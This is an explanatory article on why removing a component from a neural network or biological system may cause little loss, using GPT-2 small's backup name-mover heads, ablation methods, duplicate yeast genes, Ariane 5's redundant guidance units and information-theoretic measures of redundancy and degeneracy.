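# Redundancy, degeneracy, distributed representation and adaptive compensation: four reasons why removing a component may change little

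## Why removing one part of a network may change little

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of a system and measure what the system then does worse. Biologists do this to genes and neurons. Researchers also do it to trained neural networks in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by what its internal components do. A component here is any part that an experimenter can alter separately from the rest, such as a gene, a neuron or a whole layer of a network. If removing a component makes a behaviour collapse, the component was evidently needed for that behaviour, at least under the conditions of the test. A small loss is much harder to interpret, because removing even the component that contributed most to a behaviour can cause little visible damage.

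One well-studied example is GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on sentences that end just before a person's name, and removed the three components that do most to produce the right name. The model's average score fell 11 percent, from 2.57 to 2.29, even though those components had directly contributed 2.52 points to the intact model's score.

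### The name-completion task

The task, called indirect object identification, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", because Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

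A language model assigns a number, its logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, each proportional to *e* raised to the logit. The difference between two logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln [ p(Mary) / p(John) ]

This difference is the score, and at zero the two names are equally probable. At 2.57 "Mary" is about 13 times as probable as "John", and at 2.29 about 10 times, so the damaged model still gives the right name a much higher probability. The score compares only the two names, so raising both logits equally does not change it.

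Wang and colleagues measured a mean score of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 percent of them. Gong and colleagues used a single template and 96 sentences in each of four random draws, so their starting value of 2.57 is not comparable with 3.56.

### How a transformer arrives at a name

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. For each input token, the network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. The stream begins as a representation of the token and its position, and each of the model's 12 layers adds to it.

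Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads. A head computes a weight for each token up to the present one, gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds a transformed version of it to the stream at the present position. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the tokens with large weights. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. The rest comes from an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the sum as

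z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) the output of that layer's attention heads taken together, and m(l) the output of its MLP. After the last layer, a normalisation step divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, and a matrix of learned weights, the unembedding, converts the result into logits.

Because every component adds its output to the same stream, a researcher can calculate how much each one contributed to the final sum and so to predicting "Mary" over "John". But components also read their input from the stream, so removing an early contribution changes the input to later components and may change what they add. This dependence causes most of the difficulty in interpreting ablations of language models.

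Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has occurred twice. The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this information on, which steers later heads away from "John". Three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero), then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. They attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59, and their output to the stream raises the logit of whichever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues put other names through the same copying operation, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

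Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, since training heavily penalises confident wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they removed all three name movers at once to check that they had not overlooked similar heads. The score dropped by only 5 percent, and several other heads contributed more to the right name than before, for reasons the researchers could not establish. They selected eight heads that had an effect above 2 percent and belonged to no other class, though they admit that the number was somewhat arbitrary. Four of the eight attend and copy much as the name movers do, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to one or the other occurrence of "John".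 The name movers are the primary components for this task, since they normally perform the function, and the eight heads are their backups.

### Ways of removing a component

Removing a component from a running network means overwriting its output with something else, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which substitutes zeros. Wang and colleagues avoided it because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant, and zeros remove that constant along with the information. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference sentences. These sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average preserved the grammar but lost the information about which name to repeat. The 5 percent loss in one study and the 11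 percent loss in the other therefore come from different operations and different sentences.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it had on some other input. The replacement is a value that really occurs in the model, but any single one may be unrepresentative, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts. Normalisation complicates all three methods. Removing a head often makes the final stream smaller, and the division in the normalisation step then enlarges everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024) showed in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that this alone can hide part of a loss.

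Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, in which an experimenter copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of two prompts that differ only in the landmark, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Patching between them finds the components that process the landmark, but not those that would behave the same for either prompt, such as any that only detect that the sentence is in English.

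The copying can go in two directions. Noising puts a value from the altered prompt into a normal run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts a value from the normal run into a run on the altered prompt to see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as testing whether a value is necessary and denoising as testing whether it is sufficient, and stress that neither result implies the other.

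Suppose that component C produces the right answer if either A or B has its normal value. Noising A or B alone changes nothing, because the other is still normal, so a researcher who noises one component at a time finds only C. Denoising works better here, because restoring either A or B brings the answer back. If C requires both A and B, noising works better, because noising either one breaks the answer, while denoising only one doesn't restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to the either-or arrangement, though they note that a backup usually makes up only part of the loss. Zero and mean ablation also damage a normal run, so when used on one component at a time, they miss the same components that noising does. Researchers who look for backups therefore remove several components together.

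Another technique, freezing, prevents a component from responding to a change earlier in the network. The experimenter makes the change and holds the later component at the output it had in the intact run.

### Direct and total effect

A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the answer, leaving out whatever later components do with that output. If the component adds the vector c to the stream, and w is the direction in the stream that raises the score, the direct effect is w · c. For the name-completion task, w is the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", scaled by the final normalisation. The total effect is the whole change in the answer when an experimenter alters the component and lets everything after it respond. An ordinary ablation measures this total effect. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter also freezes every later component and the normalisation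 during the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda give a small numerical example. A head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else in the network changed, removing the head would lower that logit by 0.5. In the ablated model the logit falls by only 0.2, so something downstream has made up the other 0.3:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

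Self-repair is the name for this shortfall, whatever its cause.

A component can also have a total effect with almost no direct effect. The S-inhibition heads contribute little to the score directly, but when Wang and colleagues disrupted the signal from these heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to "John" and the score dropped. Such cases suggest that ablating a component will generally have an effect at least as large as its direct effect. McGrath and colleagues reason that removing a layer destroys its own contribution and may also break later layers that depended on it.

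The three name movers show the opposite pattern. Gong and colleagues calculated the direct contributions to the score before and after removing these name movers. The row for everything else and the changes are found by subtraction.

| Direct contribution to the score | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
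| Other 133 attention heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Everything else | +0.25 | +0.22 | −0.03 |
| Score | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers have a direct effect of 2.52 and a total effect of 0.28, so self-repair comes to 2.24 points, or 89 percent of the direct effect. Gong and colleagues attribute the small loss to the eight backups, but on their own figures slightly more than half of the offsetting change came from the 133 other heads, which include the two negative name movers. Wang and colleagues had already seen both of these become less negative after the removal in their version of the experiment, and head 10.7 began to favour the right name. Some of the growth in the table may also come from normalisation, since Gong and colleagues computed each column with the divisor of its own run.

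### From a small loss to a small role

When removing a part of a network changes little, it is often correct to infer that the part matters little. Most of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small contribute little to choosing between two names, so removing one of them has little effect on that choice. But removing name movers, which do help make the choice, can have nearly as small an effect. An ablation measures how well the system performs without the part. To infer what the part did while it was present, one has to assume that nothing else could do the same work and that nothing else changed when the part was removed.

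Gong and colleagues point out that this mistake may lead an auditor to believe that an intervention has removed a behaviour from a model when the computation has only taken another route. For the same reason, a researcher who ranks components by how much damage their removal does will rank the name movers far too low.

Removing a part that matters may cause only a small loss for at least four reasons. Under redundancy, the part had an interchangeable copy that behaves the same way on every input, and the copy remains. Under degeneracy, a structurally different part can do the same job under the conditions of the test, although the two would behave differently under other conditions. In a distributed representation, many units carry the function jointly, so removing any one takes away only a small share. With adaptive compensation, the loss of one part changes what another contributes, which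 offsets some of the damage. These can occur together. The growth in the eight backups' contributions looks like adaptive compensation, while the differences in how they attend to the names suggest that they are not copies.

Published work on language models seldom distinguishes the four, and often calls any of them "redundancy" or "backup". Wang and colleagues list the backup name movers as an instance of "redundant behavior", though the same paper documents how differently the eight behave. Heimersheim and Nanda write of "redundant backup attention heads", and Gong and colleagues call the name movers and backups together a "redundant module". McGrath and colleagues do distinguish redundancy from computations that actively repair themselves. The looser usage is harmless when the point is only that the model still worked after the removal, but it is misleading when someone wants to predict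 what the model will do on other inputs. A true copy would give the right name wherever the original did, but a head that attends equally to "Mary" and "John" might not.

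## Redundancy: copies of the same part

Redundancy is strict when replacing one copy with a duplicate of another makes no difference on any input. In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, Paclet and Duprat (2026) use "redundancy" in a similar sense for the control of movement, and point out that redundancy cannot be distinguished from degeneracy by observations in a single context.

Write f(A, B) for the output of a system with part A in one position and part B in another. If the two are copies, then for every input

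f(A, B) = f(A, A) = f(B, B)

Swapping the two parts, which gives f(B, A), is a much weaker test. A transformer layer adds up the outputs of its attention heads, so swapping two heads in the same layer has no effect, however different they are. To find out whether they are copies, a researcher has to overwrite one head's output with the other's.

### Working copies and spares

Engineers distinguish copies that all run at once from spares held in reserve. NASA's *Active Redundancy* recommends running copies at once as an option when a single component is not reliable enough. PTC's *Standby (or Passive) Redundancy Group* describes the reserve arrangement, in which one item does the work and a passive item takes over if the first fails.

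Suppose that a unit has a probability of 0.1 of failing during a mission, and that the system needs one working unit. Two units that run side by side and fail independently will both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A spare that cannot fail while idle does somewhat better, because it is at risk only for the time left after the first failure. If both units have the same constant failure rate λ when running, the pair survives a mission of length t with probability

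e^(−λt) × (1 + λt)

The first unit survives with probability e^(−λt) = 0.9, so λt is about 0.105, and the pair fails with probability about 0.005. This calculation assumes a perfect switch. If the switch fails to bring in the spare one time in twenty, that probability rises to about 0.01 and the advantage disappears. NASA's *Redundancy Switching Analysis* (1995) therefore calls for a detailed check that the failure of one unit cannot block the transfer to the other.

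When copies of a part run at the same time, the copies left after an ablation were already contributing before it and don't have to change. A spare contributes nothing until the first unit fails. Even if the spare is an exact copy of that unit, its start-up is also a case of adaptive compensation.

These figures assume that the units fail independently. Suppose instead that some event with probability *c* disables both units at once, and that otherwise each fails separately with probability *p*. Two units running side by side then fail together with probability

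c + (1 − c) × p²

With *c* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.1, this comes to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, about six times the figure for independent units. A third copy lowers it only to about 0.051, and no number of copies can bring it below 0.05.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, had two inertial reference systems to supply its guidance and attitude data. They had identical hardware and software, and one ran on standby. According to the inquiry board's report, the standby unit failed 36.7 seconds into the flight sequence, when a variable related to horizontal velocity exceeded a limit in its software. The active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. The rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded at about 3,700 metres (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996).

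If strict copies of a part are deterministic and receive the same input, an input that makes one of them fail makes all of them fail. Copies therefore protect a system against damage to one of them, but not against inputs that their shared design handles badly.

### How copies combine

Exact copies can look useless or essential in an ablation, depending on how the system combines their outputs. In the table, two copies each output 1. The interaction is the loss from removing both minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone.

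| How the system combines the outputs | Intact | One removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds them, up to a ceiling of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Gives 1 if the sum reaches 2, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

When the outputs of n copies add, removing one reduces the total by 1/n. When the readout has a ceiling, it saturates and removing one copy changes nothing, as in the OR gate from the discussion of noising. When the system has a threshold that only two copies together can reach, each copy looks indispensable. The interaction between two copies can therefore be positive, zero or negative, so removing both together cannot by itself identify them as copies.

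The choice of score can also create a ceiling. Suppose two identical heads each add 3 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and nothing else favours either name. Removing one head halves the difference, from 6 to 3. But the probability of "Mary", counting only these two names, falls only from 99.8 to 95.3 percent, then drops to 50 percent when the second head is also removed. A researcher would therefore attribute half the total effect to the first head when scoring logits, but less than a tenth when scoring probabilities.

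### Duplicate genes

Biologists have tested genes for redundancy on a large scale. When a gene duplicates, the cell at first has two equivalent copies, called paralogs, which then accumulate separate mutations. Many paralog pairs in baker's yeast date from a duplication of the whole genome about 100 million years ago.

Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues (2003), in *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations*, used fitness data from a nearly complete set of yeast strains that each lacked one gene. Cells were more likely to cope with the loss of a gene if it had a duplicate, especially one with a similar sequence. The researchers estimated that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of the deletions that have no visible effect. *All duplicates are not equal* similarly reports that essential genes, which a cell cannot live without, make up about 8 percent of duplicates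 and 29 percent of other genes.

These comparisons show that genes with duplicates are more dispensable, but the duplicates may not be the reason. Ihmels, Collins and colleagues (2007), in *Backup without redundancy*, cite another possible explanation, that genes whose deletion has severe effects are less likely to duplicate or to keep their duplicates. Researchers have to delete both copies to find out whether the second compensates for the loss of the first.

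Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, did this for 201 duplicate pairs. They measured how fast yeast grew in a rich medium without one gene, without the other and without both, and made the same comparison for 90 pairs of unrelated single-copy genes. On their scale, a fitness W of 1 means normal growth and 0 means no growth. If two genes act independently, their effects should multiply, so two deletions that each reduce fitness to 0.9 should together reduce it to 0.81. Dean and colleagues call a pair redundant if the double deletion does worse than that:

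W(AB) < W(A) × W(B)

This held for 69 of the 201 duplicate pairs, or 34 percent, including 49 pairs in which the double deletion was lethal. Only 2 of the 90 control pairs met the same criterion, about as many as chance would produce. Dean and colleagues admit that the 34 percent may be somewhat too high, because they left out 32 pairs in which losing one of the genes is already lethal. Redundancy was much more common among pairs of genes for ribosomal proteins (30 of 36), which are part of the cell's protein-making machinery, than among the other pairs (39 of 165).

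They then estimated how much of each pair's effect on growth the two genes had in common:

R = [W(A) × W(B) − W(AB)] / [1 − W(AB)]

R is 0 if the effects of the two deletions multiply, and 1 if losing either gene has no effect while the other remains. If each single deletion leaves a fitness of 0.9 and the double deletion leaves 0.6, R is (0.81 − 0.6) / 0.4, or about 0.53. Dean and colleagues could calculate R reliably for only 30 duplicate pairs. Half had values above 0.29 and eight were above 0.69, so the overlap was usually partial.

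Even an R of 1 would not prove that two genes are copies. Dean and colleagues note that genes with very different biochemical functions can count as redundant by their definition if each can partly make up for the other's effect on growth. They also tested only one growth medium.

Ihmels and colleagues applied a stricter test using maps of genetic interactions, which record how yeast grows when two genes are missing. Of 59 duplicate genes whose loss alone had little or no effect, 17 had a strong harmful interaction with their paralog. That matched the number of extra dispensable genes among the duplicates compared with single-copy genes, which supports the idea that the paralogs provided backup. Something else must explain why yeast can do without the other 42.

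The genes with a working backup had about as many harmful interactions as other genes. If the backup were a perfect copy, a gene would interact harmfully only with its paralog, because its loss would matter only when the copy was missing too. Across 51 drugs and growth conditions, deleting the backed-up genes also did at least as much damage on average as deleting other genes. Their paralogs could compensate for their loss in the rich medium but not in general.

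Two pairs of genes for histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, came closest to being strict copies. Ihmels and colleagues report that the genes within each pair have identical coding sequences and similar, high levels of expression, and that each can compensate for the loss of the other in the rich medium. Even so, deleting one was harmful in combination with many other deletions. Ihmels and colleagues think yeast keeps both because it needs a large amount of the protein, much as the system with a threshold needs both of its copies. The genes within a pair also had some interactions they did not share, which suggests they may have diverged slightly.

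Perfect backups are likely to be rare in cells, because if a cell can lose one copy without harm, natural selection does not remove mutations that disable it. Over time, that copy tends to decay. Two copies are more likely to last if each does something the other cannot, or if the cell needs the output of both. In either case, losing one harms the cell under some conditions.

The contribution of duplicates also varies between species. Hannay, Marcotte and Vogel (2008), in *Buffering by gene duplicates*, measured how much having a duplicate changed the chance of surviving a gene's loss in eleven organisms. The chance was 13 percent higher in the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, the largest increase, and 12 percent higher in yeast, but 7 percent lower in mice. These are relative changes in survival, so they cannot be compared with Gu and colleagues' estimate of a quarter, which is a share of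 the harmless deletions. Hannay and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms, such as alternative metabolic pathways, probably account for most of the robustness.

### Duplicates in neural networks

Artificial networks can develop something closer to strict copies. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied the last layer before the output in image-processing networks. When this layer was wide enough, its neurons tended to split into groups that carried identical information and differed only by statistically independent noise. Above a critical width, the number of groups grew linearly with width. The redundant neurons appeared only when the network made no errors on its training data and was trained with regularisation, which discourages overly complex solutions.

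*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes one of the experiments behind this result, on networks trained to sort small images into ten classes. The experimenter keeps a random "chunk" of the last layer's neurons, deletes the others and their connections, and measures the accuracy without retraining. The paper proposes that wider networks do better because they average over more "clones", each with its own noise. If *n* clones each have independent noise of variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*n*. Losing one clone out of ten therefore raises the standard deviation of the noise by only about 5 percent.

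This is better evidence for copies than a harmless deletion alone, because Doimo and colleagues also examined how the groups differ. But the copies are groups of neurons, and a single neuron need not match any other. Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, summarise the finding as groups of nearly identical neurons, but the chunk experiment can't show that the neurons within a group are nearly identical. They may carry the information jointly, in which case the layer has redundancy between groups and a distributed representation within each one.

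The same question applies to pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig found that they could remove a large share of the attention heads from trained transformers with little loss of performance, and that some layers could be reduced to a single head. This showed that many heads were dispensable on the tests used, but it did not show that they were copies of the heads that remained.

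Bi and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which a random subset of neurons from a pretrained network's intermediate layers did almost as well on new tasks as the whole layer. They take this as a sign of "interchangeable units", but random subsets would also do well if the information were spread widely and every neuron carried a slightly different part of it, so the result does not show that any two neurons are copies.

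### Cases near the boundary

Suppose two neurons have the same incoming weights, and therefore the same activation on every input, but later neurons multiply the first one's activation by 2 and the second one's by 3. Removing the second neuron eliminates three fifths of their combined contribution, yet a single neuron with the same incoming weights and an outgoing weight of 5 could replace both without changing the output on any input. Their activations are strict copies but their contributions to the output are not, so whether two parts count as copies can depend on whether a part includes its outgoing weights.

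*Dissection of the role of a Src homology 3 domain* describes two yeast proteins, Myo3 and Myo5, that come from duplicate genes. Each contains an SH3 domain, a segment that binds to other proteins, but their binding partners differ subtly. Swapping the domains between the two proteins showed that very few of these differences, if any, came from the domains themselves, so the domains are nearly interchangeable even though the whole proteins are not.

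Two exact copies may also depend on the same input. If two identical heads both need information from one earlier head, the model can lose either of them, but losing the earlier head disables both. The three name movers in GPT-2 small, which are not known to be copies, have a similar weakness because they all use the signal from the S-inhibition heads.

Duplicate genes (paralogs) are no longer strictly redundant once they behave differently on any input, though they may still compensate for each other's loss on other inputs. *Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness* discusses such a case in Hst1p and Sir2p, a pair of yeast enzymes from duplicate genes. Divergence can also make paralogs depend on each other, so that losing one impairs the other. *PARPAL* mentions such pairs, whose dependence often arises because their proteins bind to each other. Genes with a common origin therefore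 don't necessarily back each other up, and even those that do may not be strictly redundant.

Whether near-copies count as redundant depends on how large a difference the researcher is willing to ignore. The outputs of two attention heads might differ by at most 1 percent on ordinary sentences but be completely different on rare names. A claim that the heads are redundant should therefore specify the tolerance and the range of inputs.

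### Removing and swapping the copies

Strict redundancy predicts that the loss depends only on how many copies a researcher removes. With three copies, the three single removals should cause equal losses, as should the three double removals. The yeast data of Gu and colleagues go against this prediction, because a severe effect was more likely when they deleted the more highly expressed gene of a pair. Removing all the copies measures what the group contributes, including any contribution hidden by a ceiling effect. Pairs of unrelated parts, like the 90 control pairs in the yeast experiment, show how much interaction to expect without redundancy.

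The researcher also has to swap the parts by overwriting each one's output with another's. A ceiling can hide differences here too. Suppose part A outputs 1, part B outputs 0.6, and the system adds them up to a maximum of 1. The system then outputs 1 whether it has A and B, two copies of A, or two copies of B. With only one part present, it outputs 1 for A and 0.6 for B. The researcher should therefore repeat the swap with the other suspected copies removed, and on inputs other than those that first suggested a match.

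If the parts pass these tests, one description covers the whole group. A researcher can work out what one copy does and apply the result to the rest, adding only how many copies there are and how the system combines them. If removing the parts together breaks the behaviour but they fail the swap test, each part needs its own description.

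## Degeneracy: different parts that can do the same job

Two parts can back each other up without being copies. They may be degenerate if removing both breaks a behaviour but neither can replace the other on every input.

Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or produce the same output. They give the genetic code and the immune system as well-known examples. In the immune system, T cells with different receptors can recognise different fragments of the same virus, and all these cells lead to an attack on it. Edelman and Gally argue that degeneracy is found throughout biology, from genes and cells to whole populations.

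Their definition does not specify how far the equivalence must extend. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, adds that the parts are interchangeable only under certain conditions and do different things under others. For example, cells can process glucose through either glycolysis or the pentose phosphate pathway, two chains of reactions. Each can substitute for the other if necessary, though their overall effects on the cell's chemistry differ. Similarly, yeast adhesins, proteins that make cells stick to things, normally have separate roles during development but can perform each other's functions when the cell makes them in different amounts.

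Whitacre discusses Edelman and Gally's observation that planned systems usually lack degenerate parts. Designers tend to give each component one job and add copies where they want reliability. Copies share the same weaknesses, as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 did, but parts that work differently may fail on different inputs. Whitacre also reports simulations that compared redundant proteins with degenerate ones while keeping the total of all protein functions equal. Both kinds of system withstood mutations, but the degenerate systems produced many more new traits for natural selection to act on. Because these were abstract models, they show that degeneracy can have both benefits, but not how much it contributes to either in real organisms.

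### Synonymous codons

Genes specify proteins in three-letter units called codons. Of the 64 possible codons, 61 each stand for one of 20 amino acids and three mark the end of a protein, so most amino acids have several synonymous codons. For example, GGU, GGC, GGA and GGG all stand for glycine. Biologists call the code both degenerate and redundant, sometimes in the same passage. *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology* presents codons as the most straightforward example of degeneracy in cells and refers to "this redundancy" in the next sentence.

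Either word can be right, depending on the output. The two codons are strictly interchangeable if the output is the protein's amino acid sequence, because replacing GGU with GGC never changes it. They may behave differently if the output is the amount of protein the cell makes, because cells often use different adaptor molecules to read synonymous codons, and the supply of these molecules varies. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, cite work on bacteria by Subramaniam, Pan and Cluzel (2013), who found that environmental changes "lift the degeneracy" of the code, so that the choice among synonymous codons affects protein levels.

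### Measuring overlap with information theory

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, proposed a way to calculate how redundant or degenerate a network is. Their measures use entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between some units X and an output O is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

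MI(X; O) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O)

Here H(X, O) is the entropy of X and O taken together. If X is a fair coin flip and O always equals X, all three entropies are 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If O is independent of X, H(X, O) is the sum of the other two entropies and the mutual information is 0.

Mutual information has no direction. As Paclet and Duprat point out, a nerve cell and a muscle may share information because the cell drives the muscle, because the muscle sends signals back to the cell, or because something else drives both. Tononi and colleagues therefore inject random noise into a subset of units and measure the mutual information while the noise is present. If nothing else in the network varies, any variation in the output must come from those units. The superscript P, for perturbation, marks quantities measured this way.

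For a system X with n units, redundancy is the information that the units give one at a time, added up, minus the information that they give together:

R(X; O) = Σᵢ MIᴾ(Xᵢ; O) − MIᴾ(X; O)

If every unit affects a different aspect of the output, the two terms are equal and R is 0. R is large if each unit alone has most of the influence that the whole system has.

Degeneracy compares groups of every size k, from single units up to the whole system:

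D(X; O) = Σₖ [ ⟨MIᴾ(Xᵏ; O)⟩ − (k/n) × MIᴾ(X; O) ]

The angle brackets stand for the average over all groups of k units. The second term is the information such a group would provide if information grew in proportion to group size, so half of the units would provide half of the information. D adds up how far the actual averages exceed this proportional share.

Light switches make a system small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose flipping a switch always toggles the lights it controls, as on a staircase where several switches control one light. All switches start off. To perturb a group of switches, the experimenter sets each switch in the group by tossing a fair coin and leaves the rest off.

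In the simplest arrangement, each of four switches controls its own light. In another, all four control the same light, so they are copies. A third arrangement has three lights, A, B and C. Switch 1 toggles A, switch 2 toggles B, switch 3 toggles C, and switch 4 toggles all three. No two switches do the same thing, but any three of them can produce all eight patterns of light. If switch 3 breaks, flipping switches 1, 2 and 4 has the same result as flipping switch 3 would have had, because it toggles C once and toggles A and B twice, which leaves them unchanged.

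| | Four lights, one switch each | One light, four switches | Three lights, overlapping switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from 1 switch (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From 2 switches | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| From 3 switches | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| From all 4 switches | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Redundancy R | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Degeneracy D | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For the four copies, R is 4 × 1 − 1 = 3, and D is

(1 − 0.25) + (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.75) + (1 − 1) = 1.5

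For the overlapping switches, R is 4 × 1 − 3 = 1, and D is

(1 − 0.75) + (2 − 1.5) + (3 − 2.25) + (3 − 3) = 1.5

When one switch breaks, the others keep the same wiring, but someone has to flip a different combination of them. Kocaoglu and Alexander describe degeneracy as a different part taking over a new function after damage, but the overlapping switches can make up for a loss without any part acquiring a new function.

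### What the measures miss

The four copies and the overlapping switches have the same D, so a positive D does not show that the parts are different. Paclet and Duprat state that a fully redundant system has no degeneracy because two terms in an equivalent version of the formula cancel. These terms do not cancel for the four copies, even though each switch alone has as much influence as the whole system.

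The measure distinguishes the two cases better in larger systems. Seven switches that all control one light have a D of 3. If the seven switches instead control three lights, and each toggles a different combination of them, D is 5.8. With only two units, D is always half the redundancy measure R, so it gives no information beyond R about whether two particular components are copies.

The measures also ignore how a part affects the output. A switch that turns a light on when flipped up supplies 1 bit of information about the light, and so does a switch wired to turn it off when flipped up. An attention head that raises the logit of "Mary" and a head that lowers it can likewise have the same mutual information with the model's answer. Two parts can therefore share all their information about an output while working by different mechanisms, or even opposing each other.

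R can also understate overlap, as Paclet and Duprat acknowledge, because the formula subtracts any information that appears only when units act together. Suppose a light comes on only if two switches are both on. Perturbing either switch while the other stays off never changes the light, so each supplies 0 bits alone. Together they supply 0.81 bits, so R is −0.81. A system that contains such a pair as well as some copies can have an R near zero despite having plenty of overlap.

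Kocaoglu and Alexander found practical problems when they applied the measure to simulated networks of ten genes, each either on or off. Cutting connections made the networks appear more degenerate. They suspected that the cuts had isolated some genes, whose constant activity was wrongly counted as robustness. When they gave every gene a 5 percent chance of flipping at random, degeneracy fell as they cut more connections. A network of 100 such genes has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states, and they concluded that calculating the measure this way is infeasible even for moderately sized networks. A language model has far more units, and their activity can take many values.

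### Three uses of the word

The glucose pathways and the overlapping switches are parts of one system. Researchers also call whole systems degenerate when they behave alike but are organised differently inside. A well-known example comes from Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), who simulated the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of nerve activity that drives part of a crustacean's stomach.

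According to Paclet and Duprat, Prinz and colleagues built about 20 million versions of this circuit by independently varying the strengths of seven synapses (connections between neurons) and the properties of three types of neuron. They compared each version with fifteen criteria from biological recordings. About 2 percent, or roughly 400,000 circuits, met all fifteen, and the synaptic strengths in these circuits varied by a factor of about 100.

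An animal, however, has only one such circuit at a time. Finding 400,000 working circuits does not show that any of them contains a backup, and a particular circuit might fail if it lost a single synapse. The simulations also do not show that the circuits would remain equivalent in other conditions, because Prinz and colleagues simulated each circuit in only one, as Paclet and Duprat note. Paclet and Duprat also note that one of the synapses was weak in all the working circuits, which suggests that the synapses' contributions are not interchangeable.

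Artificial networks also reach different solutions to the same task. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which feed their previous activity back in as an input. The four tasks were to remember the last signal on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate a sine wave, and keep track of a position from a series of movements. They trained each network to a fixed level of error for its task, so the networks they compared performed about equally well.

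They then measured differences at three levels. For behaviour, they lengthened the delay or the whole trial beyond what the networks had met in training, and calculated the standard deviation of the errors across networks. For dynamics, they compared the rules that best described how each network's activity changed from one moment to the next. For weights, they used the distance

d(W₁, W₂) = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

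where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of connection strengths within two networks, and P is any reordering of the units. Taking the minimum over all reorderings prevents two identical networks from appearing different because their units are listed in another order.

When Huang and colleagues made the tasks harder, the networks' dynamics became more alike while their weights became more different. Larger networks were more alike in weights, dynamics and behaviour. The degree of degeneracy thus depends on which of these one measures. Paclet and Duprat argue that differences in weights and dynamics show only how widely the solutions are spread. The behavioural test also checks whether networks that performed equally well in training still do so in a new situation.

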